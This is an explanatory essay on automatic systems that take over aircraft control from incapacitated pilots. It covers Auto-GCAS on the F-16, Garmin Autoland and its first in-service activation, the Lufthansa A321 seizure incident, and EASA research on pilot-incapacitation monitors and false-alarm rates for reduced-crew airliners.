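A pilot may fly towards the ground because he is unconscious, has mistaken a descent for a climb, or is staring at a target. A heart monitor or an eye tracker would give very different readings in these cases, but Auto-GCAS responds the same way to all of them because in each the aircraft's path meets the ground. *Auto GCAS*, a description by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists distracted, overloaded, incapacitated and unconscious pilots as people the system protects without their having to act.

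The Air Force also has a system that flies a recovery when the pilot activates it. According to The Aviationist, this helps pilots who realise that they are disoriented and can still act. It cannot help those who don't realise, and they are in more danger. Auto-GCAS covers both groups because it doesn't depend on the pilot's understanding of the situation.

The rule also avoids the problem that a disagreement between pilot and machine does not show which of them is wrong. Pilots can reasonably disagree with a computer about whether to divert or which runway to use, but almost no pilot wants to fly into the ground, so there is very little to disagree about by the time a recovery must start. Waiting until then raises the probability that the pilot needs help, in most flights to far above any sensible takeover threshold.

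False takeovers are still possible. The map or the position could be wrong, or an able pilot may be planning a later and harder pull than the computer's. In the formula above, an 8 g pull from Ocho's dive takes about 1,900 feet instead of 3,200, so a pilot who intends to pull at 8 g could safely descend more than a thousand feet past the point where the computer would have taken over. Relying on a pull that strong is risky because it could make the pilot pass out. But fighter crews do fly low and dive at targets on purpose, and the designers had to allow for that.

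They did so by ranking the system's requirements. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's *Airman* magazine, gives the order:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and keep close formation.
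3. **Prevent collisions.** It must fly the aircraft away from the ground.

Preventing a crash is the system's purpose, but it ranks last among the requirements because the computer runs on every flight, and on nearly all of them nobody is about to crash. A pull-up caused by a faulty sensor could create an accident on one of those flights. The FAA VAIL Project gives the example of a computer that cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is, and so might pull it into the ground. Under the first requirement, the system shuts itself off in that situation. The designers accept some missed takeovers to avoid the most dangerous false ones.

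### The override and the off switch

The pilot can override Auto-GCAS and cancel the manoeuvre, so authority is two-way. The report on the Thunderbirds crash notes that up to 70 per cent of people flail their arms and legs towards the end of a blackout. An unconscious pilot could therefore move the stick involuntarily, so stick movement alone should not cancel a recovery. In Ocho's case, pulling the stick added to the manoeuvre without stopping it.

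The FAA VAIL Project cites research showing that pilots switch off automation that keeps interfering with normal flying, and warns that unnecessary pull-ups could distract or disorient a pilot. This is the practical reason for ranking non-interference above preventing collisions. An earlier trigger would give a larger margin in each dive, but it might save fewer pilots if more of them turned the system off as a result.

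Shapiro writes that the system prompts the pilot to act before it takes over. An able pilot can then recover the aircraft without a takeover, though in a steep dive the prompt cannot last long.

The two pilots involved in the 2016 save were enthusiastic about Auto-GCAS. Major Luke O'Sullivan, the instructor, said that it "does what it's supposed to and it works," and that meeting the engineers had shown him how much testing went into making sure it would not interfere with his flying. Pilots in his squadron are briefed on what it does. But both men had just seen it save a life, so their confidence is weak evidence of how pilots who have experienced only its mistakes feel about it.

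A better reason to expect pilots to accept Auto-GCAS is that it mostly does what they would have done if they had been awake or had seen the ground. Inagaki and Sheridan expected people to resent such help less than being blocked.

### What the record supports

Auto-GCAS nearly did not enter service. According to Shapiro, it worked fully in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of data about crashes involving disorientation. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the data and found that it counted accidents but not hours flown. After including the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots reacting too slowly or being incapacitated, rather than from combat or mechanical failure. He estimated that each dollar spent on Auto-GCAS would save 65 dollars' worth of aircraft.

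Testing ended in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. This is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works, although by a standard statistical rule the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 550. It is weaker evidence of how the system performs over years of ordinary service, with worn sensors and in situations the tests did not cover.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli division said in 2026 that it had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language report on Israel's plan to install the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop it, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Neither the company's page nor the laboratory's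 is dated, so the laboratory's figures may be older. Both pilot counts already exceed the ten lives that the Air Force expected in 2016 to save over the remaining service life of its F-16s.

Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without Auto-GCAS. That is easy when the pilot stays unconscious throughout the recovery. It is harder in a case like Ocho's, because he woke as the system was acting and pulled up himself. I would still count his case, since he was disoriented and had to roll the jet upright, but the total includes judgements like this one.

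The published counts also do not show how often Auto-GCAS took control from a pilot who was about to recover anyway, or how often it failed to activate when it should have.

The Safety Center told Popular Science of eight G-LOC episodes in the 2020 fiscal year, none of which hurt a pilot or damaged an aircraft. Auto-GCAS acted in two. At least five of the other six involved aircraft that Popular Science does not list as having the software: two T-6A trainers, a T-38C trainer, an F-15C and an F-22A. At most one episode, then, could be a case of the system correctly not acting after an F-16 pilot passed out. Many blackouts happen high enough for the pilot to recover without the system, as the pilots in the other six episodes did.

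The Thunderbirds crash is the hardest case to classify. The Aviation Safety Network lists the jet as a Block 52, and Popular Science reports that F-16s from Block 40 onwards carry Auto-GCAS. These reports do not establish that this jet had a working system or that it was switched on. If it was on, it failed to take over. If the pilot or the team had switched it off, the crash shows the danger of being able to do so. If the jet never had it, the crash shows only the kind of accident the system is meant to prevent.

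The uncertainty matters because the FAA VAIL Project claims that F-16s had no controlled-flight-into-terrain accidents in the eight years after installation. The military definition of that category includes crashes caused by G-LOC, so the claim can be true only if the Thunderbirds jet did not count as an equipped aircraft.

Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will also begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

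### When nobody takes control back

The empty F-35 that Lawless cites shows the limit of this authority. It was a Marine Corps F-35B whose pilot had ejected over South Carolina in September 2023. According to the AFRL account of the programme, Auto-GCAS arrived on the F-35 in 2019, but this does not show that the system played any part in that flight.

Even a perfect ground-avoidance system could only have postponed the crash. It could have pulled the jet up whenever the recovery path touched the ground, returned control to an empty seat, and repeated the manoeuvre until the fuel ran out. Its calculation doesn't account for whether anyone is in the cockpit. This does no harm when a pilot has blacked out in a turn, because he can usually fly again within a couple of minutes and the system only has to keep him alive until then.

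The pilot of N611VG, a Citation with four people aboard, would not have recovered at 34,000 feet without oxygen. Pulling the aircraft up at the end of its flight would have left everyone aboard in the same situation with less fuel.

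## Light aircraft that land themselves: Garmin Autoland

Since 2020, Garmin, an American maker of cockpit electronics, has offered Autoland on new light aircraft. The system can do what N611VG needed, which was to descend to breathable air and then land. According to The Air Current, an aviation publication, the direct inspiration for Autoland was an earlier accident much like N611VG's, in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and its pilots became incapacitated. The Air Force pilots who intercepted the Learjet saw what looked like frost on its windshields.

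### What makes it take over

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button. A passenger can see that the pilot has collapsed, which is better evidence than any timer can provide. The button is on the ceiling between the front seats in a Cirrus and at the top of the instrument panel in a Piper M600, according to *Emergency Autoland*, a page by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. In the King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, a hinged guard protects the button from accidental presses (King Air Magazine, 2023). The Epic E1000 AX has activation points in several parts of the cabin (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*).

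If a pilot flying alone is incapacitated, nobody can press the button, so the system also monitors how long the pilot has gone without using the cockpit controls. After a long period without input, the system displays a message asking whether the pilot is alert, and the pilot presses a key to answer. The manufacturer of each aircraft sets the timing, which can differ between day and night, according to *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper by the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA). If the pilot does not answer, the aircraft makes an emergency descent and the system repeats the question (Twin & Turbine, 2019). A pilot who was only short of oxygen may have recovered enough by then to respond, in which case Autoland does not activate.

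A disoriented pilot may be using the controls constantly but badly. For this case, Garmin uses a soft limit, which nudges the controls when the aircraft banks too steeply or flies too fast or too slowly. According to *Hands off*, an article from the American Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the autopilot levels the aircraft if the pilot keeps fighting the nudges, and Autoland begins a landing if the pilot then leaves the autopilot in that mode for long enough.

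The last trigger is a loss of cabin pressure. According to *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a UK Civil Aviation Authority safety notice for pilots and controllers, the aircraft by default turns left 90 degrees and descends to 15,000 feet. Autoland activates if nobody has switched off the descent by then.

Autoland usually waits briefly before taking control, so that people on board can cancel an accidental activation. Depending on the aircraft, the delay lasts up to 10 seconds after a button press and two minutes after an automatic trigger.

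### From the takeover to the runway

Autoland sets the aircraft's transponder to 7700 (the general emergency code), broadcasts a mayday call and notifies Garmin by satellite. Unless terrain or obstacles are close, it flies straight and level for 25 seconds before turning towards an airport.

Autoland searches for airports within 200 nautical miles, or within fuel range if that is shorter, and ranks them by suitability. It needs a runway with a published satellite-guided approach. It is unlikely to choose a government airfield, an airport without air traffic services, or one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. It can avoid bad weather if it receives weather data.

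Autoland is less good at telling whether a runway is usable. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), which introduced the system to American controllers, warned them that it did not account for runway closures, construction or equipment on the runway when choosing an airport. Newer software reads digital notices of airport closures, but the UK notice says that not every aircraft has it and that some versions may still select an airport with a closed runway.

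On the way, Autoland broadcasts its position, destination, runway and estimated landing time. It repeats its messages every five minutes on 121.5 MHz, the international emergency frequency, and every 90 seconds on the airport's frequency once it is close. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, follows satellite guidance down to the runway and uses a radio altimeter to time the last part of the landing. After touchdown it brakes along the centreline, and in the King Air it shuts down the engines below 5 knots.

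Autoland cannot detect other aircraft, and it will not abandon the landing if the runway is blocked. The UK notice also says that it does not respond to instructions from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. IFATCA's paper says that it can, but the notice is more specific, and warns that TCAS may reverse its instructions to the other aircraft because Autoland does not respond. A pilot normally looks out for traffic and obstructions, but during an Autoland flight controllers and other pilots have to keep them out of the way.

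### How a pilot cancels it

An able pilot can cancel Autoland during the delay or at any time afterwards with one press of the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or stick, or of the "AP" key on the autopilot panel. The screen then shows passengers how to restart the system in case someone cancelled it by accident, according to 50SKYSHADES's *The aviation is forever changed*, a copy of Garmin's launch announcement.

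Authority is therefore two-way, and a conscious pilot can always regain control. However, a pilot with hypoxia who feels fine can also cancel a landing he needs.

A 2024 incident shows how the cancel button works when Autoland clearly should not have taken over. On 14 September, an unknown object struck the windscreen of a Cirrus Vision Jet approaching Austin, Texas. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2024) from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, a warning of an emergency landing then appeared for 10 seconds, and Autoland took control about 1,540 feet above the ground. It was off about 10 seconds later. After another four or five seconds the warning returned and Autoland took control again. This activation lasted nine seconds, and the pilot then landed normally.

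This back-and-forth is a small example of what Tessier and Dehais call competition. It did little harm, probably because each takeover ended within the 25 seconds that Autoland normally spends flying straight and level. A few seconds of such competition close to the runway could be much more dangerous.

The preliminary report does not give a cause, but it lists only three triggers for this model: the button, a full minute in level mode, and an emergency descent through 15,000 feet. The second activation came too soon for the level mode trigger and at far too low an altitude for the descent trigger. That suggests a fault in the button, its wiring or the software, perhaps caused by the impact. The FAA has treated uncommanded activation of another system on the same model as a serious hazard. It ordered owners to disable an autopilot mode linked to the jet's emergency parachute after that mode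 came on by itself in an accident and an incident.

### The landing of 20 December 2025

The first complete emergency landing came fifteen months later. A King Air B200, N479BR, left Aspen, Colorado, for Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver with two pilots and no passengers aboard. The aircraft was built in 1984, and a workshop in Missouri had installed Autoland in it in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

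The fullest account comes from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, whose statement appears in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure and both pilots put on oxygen masks. A person without oxygen at 25,000 feet typically has three to five minutes of useful consciousness, according to *Autoland in Practice*, a note from the flying school BGS. The emergency descent and then Autoland engaged automatically, and the system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, the airport the pilots were already heading for.

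The pilots could have cancelled Autoland at any point. The operator says they chose not to because they were in cloud over mountains, in icing conditions, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

The operator also cited the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design. The pilots had to accept everything the system did or cancel all of it, so they could not keep the automatic landing while making their own radio calls to the tower.

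The system announced "pilot incapacitation" on the tower frequency and said it would land on runway 30 Right in 19 minutes. The controller told another pilot that the King Air had no working radio. He cleared the King Air to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic. The aircraft flew a wide circle to the southeast, lined up and landed at about 14:20. Both occupants got out by themselves, and fire officials told AOPA that nobody needed medical treatment.

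At least one of the pilots had tried to explain. Ryan Barstad, who was flying nearby, told AIN that he heard someone report a loss of cabin pressure on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz, apparently through an oxygen mask. According to the UK notice, the microphone button transmits on that frequency while Autoland is active, which may be why the pilot was using it. Many controllers are not required to listen to it, and IFATCA says some cannot. The tower therefore received the false automated report, but the pilot's true account may have reached only other pilots.

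The FAA announced an investigation, and the NTSB said it was collecting information to decide whether to open one, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. In early January the FAA's only statement was still the one from the day of the landing, according to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*. It is unclear whether the FAA has since reached a conclusion. Until it publishes one, the account of what the pilots were thinking comes from their employer.

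### Why the takeover was reasonable and the message wrong

Strictly speaking, this was a false takeover, because both pilots could fly. But the emergency was real, and the crew chose to leave the machine in control. They kept the authority to end the landing at any time, like a captain supervising an ordinary autopilot, except that this system had engaged automatically.

Leaving Autoland on is weaker evidence that the pilots agreed with it than asking for it would have been, because a pilot who is confused, undecided or unconscious would also leave it on. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* mentions "initial confusion" before the pilots settled on monitoring. The operator's explanation is plausible, since leaving the autopilot on is sensible while dealing with a pressure failure in cloud, but the pilots had not commented publicly by early January.

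The same ambiguity explains the wrong message. Autoland does not check the pilots' condition. "Pilot incapacitation" is a fixed phrase in its standard broadcast, which the system transmitted because nobody had switched off the descent. After a loss of pressure, leaving the descent on is poor evidence of incapacitation, because an able crew would also want an emergency descent.

Evidence that is good enough for a takeover may be far too weak to support a statement about a pilot's health. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 in every 100 crews become incapacitated after a sudden loss of pressure, and that half of the 70 able crews leave the system on. Autoland would then land 65 aircraft, 35 of them with able pilots. Taking control would still be the right policy, since able pilots can cancel at once, but the broadcast that the pilot is incapacitated would be wrong more than half the time.

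### What to tell controllers and passengers

A better broadcast would include the reason for the takeover and the uncertainty about the pilots' condition, for example "Emergency Autoland active after loss of cabin pressure, pilot condition unknown." The system should be able to identify the reason, since different triggers start it in different ways. Garmin could also add a button for pilots who want the landing to continue. Pressing it would make their decision explicit and let the system report that somebody on board was conscious.

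Controllers should still assume that the pilots are incapacitated. If they are wrong, a runway is closed and an ambulance is sent unnecessarily, but wrongly assuming that a pilot can avoid traffic could lead to a collision. The UK notice tells controllers to assume a medical emergency, and the FAA warns them that their calls may go unanswered. A more accurate message would give them a reason to keep trying to reach the crew, including on the emergency frequency. It would also help prevent false reports like *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, which AVweb later updated to say that the crew had made a conscious decision.

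IFATCA wants international standards for these systems, because there is no standard phrase yet for announcing that an aircraft is landing itself. Participants in a European research project have suggested a special transponder code for incapacitated pilots. With that code, N479BR would have transmitted its false report of incapacitation again, so a code meaning only that a machine is in control would be safer. Controllers also need time to clear the runway. One team in the same project tested stopping other runway traffic when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away, and another suggested 50.

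Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence* describes how the cockpit screens switch to simple flight information and instructions for passengers, such as "keep hands and feet away". Passengers can also speak to controllers over the radio. But a passenger has to find the activation button before any of this help appears, so before take-off the pilot should point out which red button starts the landing and which one cancels it. The pilot should also explain that pressing the activation button by mistake is easy to undo, because a passenger who fears causing an accident may wait too long.

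### One landing, 2,500 aircraft

The FAA first certified Autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600. The Cirrus Vision Jet and the Daher TBM 940 followed that year, and Cirrus brought it to piston-engined aircraft in 2025. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that four more models gained certification in 2026: the HondaJet Elite II, the Embraer Phenom 300EV, the Pilatus PC-12 PRO and the Epic E1000 AX. The HondaJet and the Phenom are the first twin-engined jets to have it. In October 2026 Garmin announced that more than 2,500 aircraft carried the system, up from just over 800 in mid-2024. Nearly 250 of them received it as a retrofit.

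These figures show that people are buying Autoland, but they are almost no help in judging how reliably it works. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) counts one recorded real-world activation, which must be N479BR. Garmin calls that flight the first use "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency", which is narrower and more accurate because it does not rule out the false activations over Austin.

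The Colorado landing, one success in one attempt, is very weak statistical evidence that Autoland is reliable. A system that worked only 5 per cent of the time would still have a one in twenty chance of succeeding in its first emergency. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that Autoland works at least 95 per cent of the time would take 59 successes in a row. The true rate is unlikely to be anywhere near 5 per cent, because Garmin and the aircraft manufacturers tested the system and regulators approved it, but confidence in Autoland has to come from that testing.

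The flight was also an easier test than the emergencies Autoland is designed for. Two able pilots were watching for mistakes, and the crosswind at the airport was under 5 knots. The icing did make the flight harder. King Air Magazine noted in 2023 that Autoland does not turn on the King Air's propeller heating, so if the pilots were unconscious, the heating would stay at whatever setting they had left.

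IFATCA's paper says that automatic emergency systems have already saved lives "in several instances", but the only case it cites is that of N479BR, whose pilots were conscious and prepared to fly. There is still no recorded case of Autoland landing an aircraft whose pilot was incapacitated.

False takeovers are harder to count, because a pilot who cancels one within seconds may never report it. Garmin is better placed than anyone to count them, since the system notifies the company by satellite when it activates. If Garmin published how often Autoland takes control and how often pilots cancel it, people could judge its reliability much better than they can from the number of aircraft that carry it.

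## Detecting an incapacitated pilot in airliners with fewer crew

On 17 February 2024 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 205 people on board flew over Spain for ten minutes with nobody supervising it. The captain had gone to the lavatory, leaving the first officer alone in the cockpit, and 36 seconds after the door closed the first officer had a seizure. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Frankfurt to Seville, with the autopilot and automatic thrust engaged. CIAIAC's *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), the work of Spain's accident investigation commission, gives this timeline:

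| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:31:30 | The captain leaves and the door closes |
| 10:32:06 | The first officer's seizure begins |
| 10:32:15 | He accidentally switches off one of the seven flight control computers |
| 10:32:19 | He starts pushing hard on the right rudder pedal |
| 10:34:51 | A controller makes the first of three calls and gets no answer |
| 10:39:27 | The captain starts trying the normal door code |
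| 10:41:52 | The captain enters the emergency code |
| 10:42:04 | The captain gets in, after the first officer opens the door from inside |

The push on the pedal rolled the aircraft by 5 degrees and turned it by 2 degrees. The autopilot corrected both, and two minutes later it made the next turn on the planned route. On this model, the autopilot disconnects if the pilot moves the pedal more than 10 degrees, which takes between 450 and 500 newtons of force. The first officer's push reached 488 newtons, so the autopilot could easily have disconnected.

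CIAIAC searched European reports from 2019 to October 2024 and found three events in which a pilot suddenly became incapacitated and moved the controls involuntarily. The autopilot disconnected in two of them. Both pilots were in the cockpit each time, and the able one took over immediately. If the A321's autopilot had disconnected when the first officer pushed the pedal, more than nine and a half minutes would have passed before anyone could take over.

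The controller missed a chance to notice the problem. Just after his calls went unanswered, another Lufthansa crew contacted the next control sector, and he assumed it was the flight he had been calling.

The captain diverted to Madrid and landed about 20 minutes after taking control. The first officer's seizure was a symptom of a neurological condition that neither he nor his medical examiners had known about, and it came on too suddenly for him to warn anyone. CIAIAC concluded that a second person in the cockpit, such as a flight attendant, could have raised the alarm and opened the door. Lufthansa had once required this but dropped the rule after deciding that it did not improve safety. CIAIAC recommended that EASA tell airlines about the incident so that they could reassess the risk of leaving one pilot alone, but it did not ask for the rule to be reinstated.

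### What the second pilot is for

When one pilot collapses, the other can notice, take control and land. Airlines train their crews for this, and the A321's captain had last practised it a month before the flight.

Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, cite a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation. The other pilot took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice it, with an average of 90 seconds. That is slow compared with the seconds available to Auto-GCAS, but fast enough for an airliner cruising on autopilot.

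Even with better medical examinations, the second pilot would still be necessary. Zon and Roelen report that routine screening cannot predict more than half of all incapacitations. Doctors at Spain's aviation authority told CIAIAC that an examination would have revealed the first officer's condition only if he had already had symptoms.

The Dutch research organisation TNO (2018) studied the medical risks of older pilots for EASA. According to CIAIAC, the study classed the sudden loss of one pilot in a crew of two as a "major" failure, with an acceptable probability of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. If a pilot has a seizure while alone at the controls, with a colleague asleep, it "might be a catastrophic failure condition", according to Simons (2025), because the lone pilot may be unable to wake the other in time. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be far rarer than major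 ones. Since nobody can make seizures much rarer, the aircraft must cope with them better.

### The European study of reduced crews

Airliner cockpit crews have shrunk from five to two over about fifty years, and manufacturers are exploring a further cut. *Status and Prospect of Human Factors Engineering Research on Single Pilot Operations* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists the hoped-for benefits as lower costs, lighter cockpits and relief from a shortage of pilots.

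Airliners could fly with fewer crew under two main schemes. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots are on board, but one may sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot flies the whole trip. Both schemes depend on better automation or help from people on the ground.

EASA commissioned a study of both from a group that included the Dutch and German aerospace research centres. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments, one in an A320 on sleep and boredom and one in an A350 on equipment failures and other abnormal events. They then examined how situations such as fire, turbulence and a sick passenger would change if one pilot was asleep.

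In the experiments, the resting pilot was away for up to 150 minutes. Airlines already allow a pilot to nap during cruise, but for no more than 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery. The researchers found that grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. A pilot just woken by an emergency may therefore be in poor condition to take over from an incapacitated colleague.

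The lone pilot may also fall asleep. In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was resting, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. The experiment was small, so the percentage is uncertain. In the survey, however, pilots also mentioned fatigue more often than any other kind of incapacitation or impairment, and many said they had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so.

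A sudden loss of cabin pressure could incapacitate both pilots at once. At 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would typically have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask. Zon and Roelen are unsure whether a pilot could do this in time. The sleeping pilot is therefore a weak backup against the failure that incapacitated the pilot of N611VG.

Even a healthy pilot flying alone needs the toilet after a little more than two hours on average. A pilot who cannot wait has to hand the controls to a colleague who may still be groggy, or leave them unattended.

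In 2025, researchers concluded that they could not show eMCO, with current cockpits, to be as safe as flying with two pilots. EASA lists five main concerns: detecting incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physiological needs. The study did not show that eMCO would cause more accidents, and it could not test the best case for eMCO because manufacturers had not shared details of the monitoring systems they were developing. On SiPO, the project produced only a preliminary list of risks, in Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*.

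EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). After the study, it said it would first concentrate on introducing new cockpit technology in aircraft with two pilots. A "Smart Cockpit" that monitors crew alertness and detects incapacitation might later make smaller crews possible, but only if experience in two-pilot flights shows it improves safety. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) described this decision as a pause.

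Pilots' organisations want more than a pause. IFALPA, their international federation, told the assembly of the UN's aviation organisation that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but cannot make up for a missing pilot. That may be right, but the European study leaves open whether a future monitoring system could match a second pilot.

### Ways to tell that a pilot cannot fly

The simplest test is to ask for a response and check whether the pilot answers, as Autoland does after a long period without input. Trains have long used similar devices. An airliner needs a prompt like this during cruise because a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch anything for many minutes.

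It is hard to choose how often the aircraft should prompt the pilot. Suppose it does so every two minutes and allows 30 seconds for an answer. A pilot who collapses at a random moment will, on average, be one minute from the next prompt, so the system will detect the collapse after about 90 seconds. Human colleagues in the 1971 study took the same time on average, but the system would need about 75 prompts during a 150-minute rest. Pilots would probably hate that, and might learn to answer without paying attention.

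Cabin crew could check on the pilot instead. Visits every 15 minutes would find a collapsed pilot after seven and a half minutes on average, barely better than in the incident over Spain. Cabin crew might also not recognise that a pilot is confused, and many cargo aircraft have no cabin crew at all.

A computer can learn how a pilot normally moves the stick and look for changes. *Wetware, Hardware, or Software Incapacitation* presents two methods. According to the paper, the right moment for a takeover depends partly on how reliably the computer can detect the change. This approach suits manual flying better than cruise, when the autopilot moves the controls and the pilot normally leaves them alone.

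Senseless inputs can also be a sign of incapacitation. Within 13 seconds of his seizure starting, the A321's first officer had switched off a computer for no reason and pushed a rudder pedal, which pilots hardly ever need to do in the cruise. The aircraft gave two warnings that an able pilot would have dealt with. A program that looked for senseless inputs followed by silence could have detected this seizure faster than most colleagues detected the subtle cases of 1971, but it would have missed a pilot who quietly fainted.

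**Eyes.** A camera on the instrument panel can measure how often and how long a pilot blinks, and what share of the time the eyelids are closed. These measurements are a natural way to detect drowsiness, and the pilot doesn't have to wear anything. Zon and Roelen question whether such cameras are reliable enough in changing light or when the pilot wears sunglasses.

**Heart and brain signals.** An electrocardiogram could detect some heart problems directly, and an electroencephalogram records the brain's electrical activity. Both normally need sensors on the body. Zon and Roelen rule them out because they expect pilots to reject anything invasive, and pilots also have concerns about medical privacy. Ruling them out seems hasty, since fighter pilots tolerate much worse than a chest strap, although an airline pilot would have to wear the strap on every flight.

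Even when a system can measure a signal, it may be unclear what the signal means. Simons notes that hospitals already use many monitoring systems, but thinks researchers still have to develop reliable crew monitoring. A patient in bed is much easier to monitor than a pilot who talks, eats and turns around in his seat. Researchers have also worked on detecting milder conditions. In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Rauffet (2021) combines physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's mental workload, but a system that can do this will not necessarily recognise a stroke.

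Combining detection methods is the obvious answer because they fail in different ways. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024), the European project's review of the options, covers detection methods, a pilot survey and the requirements for certification. Zon and Roelen report its finding that no single instrument can measure every aspect of incapacitation. They judge current equipment less accurate than a co-pilot, who can see that a colleague is sweating or has changed colour and ask him about it.

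They give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for any device, so this is an expert judgement, not the result of a test comparing machines with co-pilots. The human benchmark comes from a single study, more than fifty years old, that covered only subtle incapacitation.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one pilot becomes incapacitated per million flight hours, and a monitor detects 99 per cent of cases and gives one false alarm every 10,000 hours. In a million hours it would give 100 false alarms and an average of 0.99 true ones, or about 101 false alarms for each true one.

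The incapacitation rate is the easiest of these figures to replace with real data. CIAIAC collected several studies, which disagree mainly because they count different things:

- **United States:** An FAA study found 39 incapacitations among airline pilots from 1993 to 1998, or 0.45 per million flight hours.
- **United Kingdom:** A study of 16,145 professional pilots found 36 incapacitations and 4 sudden deaths in 2004, on or off duty. If these were equally likely at any hour of the year, the rate was 0.28 per million hours for each pilot.
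- **Australia:** Investigators received about one report per 34,000 flights by large passenger aircraft from 2010 to 2014. If the average flight lasted two hours, that is about 15 per million flight hours.

The British rate for two pilots would be 0.57 per million hours, close to the American rate. The Australian rate is much higher because it includes many milder problems, mostly stomach illness and laser strikes.

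With the monitor's assumed performance unchanged, the three rates give very different results:

| Rate used | Incapacitations per million hours | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 1 | 101 |
| US, whole crew | 0.45 | 224 |
| UK, one pilot | 0.28 | About 360 |
| Australia, whole crew | About 15 | About 7 |

The British figure is the most relevant to a monitor that watches one pilot, because the monitor is needed for the rare pilot who cannot notice the problem and report it. A pilot with food poisoning can usually ask for help, so the Australian figure is less relevant, even though it looks better. CIAIAC found 287 European reports of incapacitation, and in the vast majority the pilot noticed the problem and told the crew.

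The 99 per cent and the one false alarm in 10,000 hours are still guesses. For half of its alarms to be true at the British rate, a better monitor could give at most one false alarm every 3.6 million hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take nearly 11 million hours of monitoring without a false alarm. The FAA's figures imply that US airlines flew about 14 million hours a year in the 1990s, so even with monitors on both pilots, the whole industry would have needed more than four months to complete the test.

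This is a good argument for EASA's plan to try out the technology in two-pilot aircraft. Airlines could collect millions of hours of data while a second pilot was there to recognize false alarms.

Two-pilot flights would be far less useful for measuring how often the monitor misses a real case. Showing that it detects at least 99 per cent of cases would take 299 detections in a row, and at the British rate, that many cases would occur in about a billion flying hours. Engineers would have to use volunteers pretending to be incapacitated, hospital recordings, or both instead, although neither is quite the same as a pilot having a seizure in the cockpit.

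### Making a false alarm cheap

Even at a ratio of 360 to 1, a pilot who flies 500 hours a year would get only one false alarm every 20 years. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the aircraft does after an alarm.

At the British rate, a pilot who has set off the alarm has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being incapacitated. This is below the takeover thresholds in the earlier examples, so the aircraft should prompt the pilot first. If able pilots again miss one prompt in 20, silence after the first prompt raises the probability to about 5 per cent, and silence after a second, independent prompt raises it to about 53 per cent.

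In practice the two prompts would not be independent, because a sleeping pilot would miss both. But a sleeping pilot can't fly the aircraft either, and a loud enough prompt will wake him. Dozing seems to be far more common than seizures, so waking pilots may be the most useful thing such a monitor does.

#### Calling the other pilot

In eMCO, if the pilot at the controls doesn't answer a prompt, the next step is to wake the resting pilot, who loses some sleep if the alarm is false. Alerting the other pilot would also have helped on the A321, where a chime in the cabin could have brought the captain back within a minute or two.

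Until the second pilot is ready, the aircraft must fly itself, and Zon and Roelen say that it must also stop the incapacitated pilot from interfering with the controls. This would require a change in authority. Normally, a hard push on the pedal disconnects the autopilot because designers assume that the pilot intends it. After several unanswered prompts, that assumption is no longer safe, so the aircraft should ignore the pedal and return control only after a more deliberate action, such as answering the prompt. An able pilot who had missed the prompts could do this in a second or two.

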